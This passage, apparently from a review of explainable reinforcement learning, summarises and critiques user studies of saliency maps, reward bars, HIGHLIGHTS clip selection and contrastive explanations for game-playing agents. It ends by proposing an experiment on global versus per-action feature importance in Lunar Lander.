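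In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) compared saliency maps with reward bars, which show how much each type of reward contributes to an action's value. In their strategy game, one bar showed the points the agent expected to gain from destroying enemy forts, and another showed the points it expected to lose through damage to its allies. They assigned 124 people without AI training to see maps, bars, both or neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation assigned to their group. At the end, they described how the agent worked.

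Only the group with both explanations described the agent significantly better than the group with neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, the bars had a significant effect (p = 0.012) and the maps a weaker one (p = 0.086). Participants also learned different things from the two. The agent's faulty value estimates made it expect penalties for harming allies even when it attacked enemies. All eight participants who noticed this had seen the bars. Of the 15 who noticed that the agent behaved differently when close to death, 10 had seen the maps. Accuracy in predicting the next attack varied widely from one decision to another, and no group seemed to improve with practice.

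Which explanations people prefer is a separate question from what they understand. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018), 82 participants preferred explanations of a strategy to explanations of one action. According to the paper, the best single action was usually obvious in its example, so explaining it may have seemed pointless.

### Which moments to show

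In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (2021), Huber, Weitz and colleagues describe what they believe was the first user study to combine the two kinds of explanation for reinforcement-learning agents. (Huber and one co-author also worked on the saliency benchmark described earlier.) The global explanation was a summary made up of five short clips of an agent playing Pac-Man. Some participants saw clips drawn at random from the agent's games, so common situations were the most likely to appear. Others saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a program that picks states where the best action is worth much more than the second best and skips any that resemble those already chosen. Half of each group also saw saliency maps overlaid on the clips.

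The 133 participants studied three agents. One had learned from the normal score, one earned rewards only for power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. Participants picked the objects they thought mattered most to each agent, gaining or losing points for their choices, and then judged which agent in each pair played better.

| Task | Random clips | Random clips and maps | HIGHLIGHTS | HIGHLIGHTS and maps |
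|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for picking objects | 1.5 | 0.73 | 2.5 | 2.55 |
| Pairs judged correctly | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |

The researchers measured effect size with the rank-biserial correlation, which is 0 when two groups do equally well and 1 when everyone in one group beats everyone in the other. An effect of 0.30 means that a random member of the better group beats a random member of the other 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Without maps, choosing clips by HIGHLIGHTS had an effect of 0.34 on picking objects and 0.30 on comparing agents. With maps, the effect was 0.58 on picking objects and 0.13 on comparing agents, but the effect on comparing agents was not significant.

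Adding maps had no significant effect on either task. Participants who had the maps on screen mentioned them in fewer than a third of their justifications. Participants with AI training compared agents better with maps than without, but there were only four or five of them in each group.

Random clips, like global importance scores, weight each situation by how often it occurs. Huber and colleagues' participants learned more from decisive moments than from typical ones, which fits the argument that such weighting hides rare but important choices. This evidence is about clips, though, and people might read a chart of scores differently.

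### Reward bars and HIGHLIGHTS

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) replaced saliency maps with reward bars because the maps had added so little. Its two studies, one using a motorway driving game and the other Pac-Man, each recruited 164 people. After screening, 127 remained in the driving study and 159 in the Pac-Man study. Each participant saw states chosen either at random or by HIGHLIGHTS, with or without reward bars. Participants had to say which of two rewards an agent prioritised, such as driving fast or keeping to the right-hand lane, or whether it was indifferent.

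Reward bars improved accuracy in both games. HIGHLIGHTS had a significant effect only in Pac-Man, and only among people who did not see reward bars. The paper reports p values but no standardised effect sizes. If the groups were equal in size, the rank-biserial effect of adding reward bars to random states was about 0.3 in the motorway game and at least 0.4 in Pac-Man, and the effect of HIGHLIGHTS alone in Pac-Man was a little under 0.4.

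Averaged over all the agents, people with both explanations did no better than people with bars alone. Septon and colleagues argue that the combination helped when an agent's preferences differed only slightly, and give two examples:

| Preference to identify | Neither | HIGHLIGHTS | Reward bars | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up over changing lanes | 18% | 26% | 44% | 55% |
| Blue ghosts over normal pills | 12% | 30% | 20% | 31% |

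These figures are weak support. On the motorway, the 95% confidence intervals for bars alone (34% to 54%) and for both (41% to 69%) overlap considerably. In Pac-Man, HIGHLIGHTS alone did as well as the combination, and guessing among the three answers would be right 33% of the time.

The reward bars also succeeded partly because participants had to identify which reward an agent prioritized, and the bars show exactly that. The researchers acknowledge that the method may have suited the task too well. Participants with bars also saw still images while the others saw videos, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the bars. The result is good evidence that a local explanation can teach people about a whole policy, but reward bars don't show which inputs the agent uses.

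### Explaining by contrast

An explanation of one action often implies an alternative, as when an engineer asks why the robot loaded instead of driving on. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested whether contrast helps people understand a whole policy. Participants memorised the simple policy of a maze player called Alice, then used a decision tree to predict a second player's moves. A complete tree gave this player's move in every case, while a contrastive tree gave it only where it differed from Alice's and otherwise read "same as Alice". Both trees were global explanations and matched the second player's policy in at least 99% of test states.

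Of 87 people recruited, 36 failed the practice questions and were left out, so the results apply to people who are fairly comfortable with decision trees. The rest were right 72% to 92% of the time, with no significant differences between the trees. They answered faster with the complete tree when both trees were large, and when only the contrastive tree was large. When the contrastive tree was about half the size of the complete one, the times were about the same. The saving in length apparently did no more than make up for the effort of remembering Alice. (For the case with two large trees, the text gives p = 0.0074 and the appendix 0.000074. The test statistic fits the smaller figure.)

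A later study, *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), had more favourable results. It tested agents whose beliefs, goals and intentions are written out explicitly instead of learned. Contrastive explanations were significantly shorter than full ones, and people who received them reported more trust and better understanding. In some scenarios, however, people who received no explanation were more confident that the system was behaving correctly than people who received a full one. The earlier study timed people's answers, while the 2026 study asked for their opinions. The 2026 paper also advises using an alternative that the reader already expected, whereas the maze players in the earlier study had to memorise theirs.

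### Measuring understanding instead of asking about it

Of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning that Milani and colleagues surveyed, only 16 included a user study. Many of those that exist ask participants how well they understood. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, want researchers to measure what people can do with an explanation, and they compare several tests:

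- **Predicting the next action** is easy to score, but people may guess correctly, and one action reveals little about a plan that takes hundreds.
- **Identifying the goal** covers the whole policy, but requires several agents trained on different rewards.
- **Identifying the next sub-goal** suits long tasks, though nobody has an agreed definition of a sub-goal.
- **Finding a change to the state that would change the action** tests whether people know what the decision depends on. Finding the smallest such change can take a lot of computation.
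- **Timing the answers** gives a rough, noisy indication of mental effort.

Researchers can also ask people to find the causes of an agent's mistakes. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 people did this task. The trial also measured their trust, satisfaction and mental effort.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) applied the goal test in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. Each of 100 participants answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation, choosing which of the four goals the agent had. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

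| Explanation | Correct | Self-rated understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Participants thought they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, but their answers with the sentence were little better than guesses. They rated the reward forecast lowest, although it produced the second-best results. Most of its success came from one goal, losing a life, the only goal with negative rewards. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. With SARFA maps, participants felt confident or very confident about 188 of their 400 answers, and 24% of those were correct.

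SARFA's maps had helped chess players solve puzzles, so the same kind of explanation can help people find a move without helping them identify an agent's goal. This is unsurprising, because a map of what influences the next move does not show what the agent is trying to achieve. But the answers were not just random, since the most popular answer for every goal was wrong. Towers and colleagues suggest that people and the network disagreed about which features matter for a given goal. If so, even a faithful map could lead people to the same errors.

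### Reading an action off a tree

Qian and colleagues tested their surrogate for the Ms. Pac-Man agent, a decision tree, on 50 people. In each of four trials, participants received the values of some features and worked out which action the tree would choose. They then rated their trust in the tree from 1 (would not rely on it at all) to 5 (would fully rely on it). Qian and colleagues conclude that the method preserves human comprehension and trust. They report the answers, times and ratings in charts, without stating averages or testing the results against a comparison group.

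The task also measures less than the conclusion suggests. Answers were scored against the tree's choice of action, not the original agent's. Because the features have no names, a participant could answer every question by comparing numbers with thresholds, without learning anything about Ms. Pac-Man. A high trust rating would not show that the tree is trustworthy either, since participants could not check it against the network it imitates.

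It is unclear which tree the participants used. The paper says the questions come from the printed tree, but they give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands. The rule quoted earlier from that tree uses features 13, 7 and 11, with thresholds of about 20 or less. This mismatch suggests that the questions came from an earlier version of the tree.

### Sixteen scores or 144

The Ms. Pac-Man agents have 16 features and nine possible actions, so a global chart has 16 bars, while a full set of per-action scores has 144. Road Runner has 18 actions, so a full set would have 288 scores.

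More detailed explanations take longer to read. In the maze study by Narayanan and colleagues, large contrastive trees had nine or ten endpoints and small ones had four or five. Size had a clear effect, apparently on response times (p = 0.000004). For complete trees, the effect was weaker and was not significant after correction for the number of tests. In the strategy game used by Anderson and colleagues, four actions and six types of reward produced 24 bars, and each bar could have five saliency maps, for a total of 120 maps per decision. Participants had up to 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each later one, which is more time than most people auditing a real system could spend.

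A longer table also contains more mistakes. If one score in fifty is badly wrong because of sampling error, a chart of 16 scores will usually have no bad ones, but a table of 144 will have about three. These errors will tend to fall on rare actions, whose scores come from the fewest states, and a per-action table is most valuable for those actions.

The full table is seldom necessary, though. An engineer who wants to know why the agent turns left needs only one column of 16 scores, the same number as in the global chart. The table can also omit actions that the agent never takes. The logistic regression for one of the Ms. Pac-Man agents gives probabilities for only four of the nine actions, and in the worked example they add up to 1 apart from rounding, so the agent seems to have used only those four in its recorded games. This reduces the table to 64 scores. An auditor could start with the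 global chart and read an action's column only where its ranking differs from the global one. Finding those differences still requires computing every column, but a program can do that.

### The missing experiment

People who have to judge a single decision ask for information about that decision. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts reviewing explanations of credit decisions said a global SHAP chart did not help them understand. They wanted to know which factors applied to the customer's case. Their comments do not show whether this information would have improved their understanding of the decision. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) gave 20 people permutation importance, partial dependence curves and SHAP values, but both groups received all three and differed only in whether they received them one at a time or together.

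A direct test would use the same agent, features and importance method for everyone and vary only the averaging. Lunar Lander would suit it, because it has only eight features and four actions, and the ranking of the features seems to change with the action. Everyone would watch the same recorded landings, and the researchers would randomly assign people to four groups:

1. recordings only;
2. recordings and the eight global scores;
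3. recordings and all 32 per-action scores;
4. recordings and only the eight scores for the action in question.

Comparing groups 2 and 4 would show whether per-action information helps when the number of bars is the same, and comparing groups 3 and 4 would show how much the extra bars hinder people. The global and per-action scores should come from the same SHAP values for the chosen action's probability, so that the global scores are exactly the weighted means of the per-action ones.

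The questions should not favor any one display. Participants could predict which engine fires in a new state and pick the change to that state that would make the lander fire a different engine. They could also say which sensor's failure would alter the most decisions over a whole flight, a question for which the global chart should be most useful. The researchers would find the correct answers by running the agent itself, not a surrogate, and would record the time and confidence for each answer. They should report results for common and rare actions separately, because any advantage of per-action scores should be largest for rare actions with unusual feature rankings.

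About 55 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3, the size that HIGHLIGHTS had when people compared agents. An effect half as large would need about 230 per group. The study would also benefit from giving some extra participants scores from a differently trained agent without telling them. If they were as confident and satisfied as everyone else, their ratings would be weak evidence of whether an explanation is right.
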